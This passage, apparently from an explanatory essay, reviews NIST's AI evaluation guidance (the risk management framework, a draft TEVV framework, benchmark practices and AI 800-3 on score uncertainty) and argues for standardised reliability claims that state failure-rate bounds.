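NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations measure and monitor their systems, but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft released in August, gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) Pan and colleagues list the stages as setting objectives, designing evaluations that suit the context, taking the measurements and questioning the resulting evidence. A company could use the method to arrive at the billing claim, but it could also complete every stage without estimating a failure probability. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*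 (2026) presents this flexibility as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests.

NIST's other recent work deals more directly with statistics. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft voluntary practices for testing language models and agents. A companion document, AI 800-3, compares ways to estimate the uncertainty in benchmark scores. NIST found that one family of statistical models is more efficient at this than simpler methods if the models suit the data. Both documents concern benchmarks, so a company would still have to show that the benchmark resembles its customers' requests. The planned ISO/IEC specification on reliability assessment may apply more directly to the billing claim, but it is still a draft.

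There is a good case against setting the same maximum failure rate for every system, because a rate that is tolerable in a film recommender could be disastrous in a medical device. Regulators could instead require a standard form of claim and let providers choose the number. The main objection is that a precise bound can give false confidence when the test questions don't resemble real use. Requiring providers to name the users and the source of the questions would at least let buyers check for this. A standard claim would also make small samples obvious, since a provider whose system got 97 out of 100 questions right would have to report that the error rate could be as high as 7.6%.
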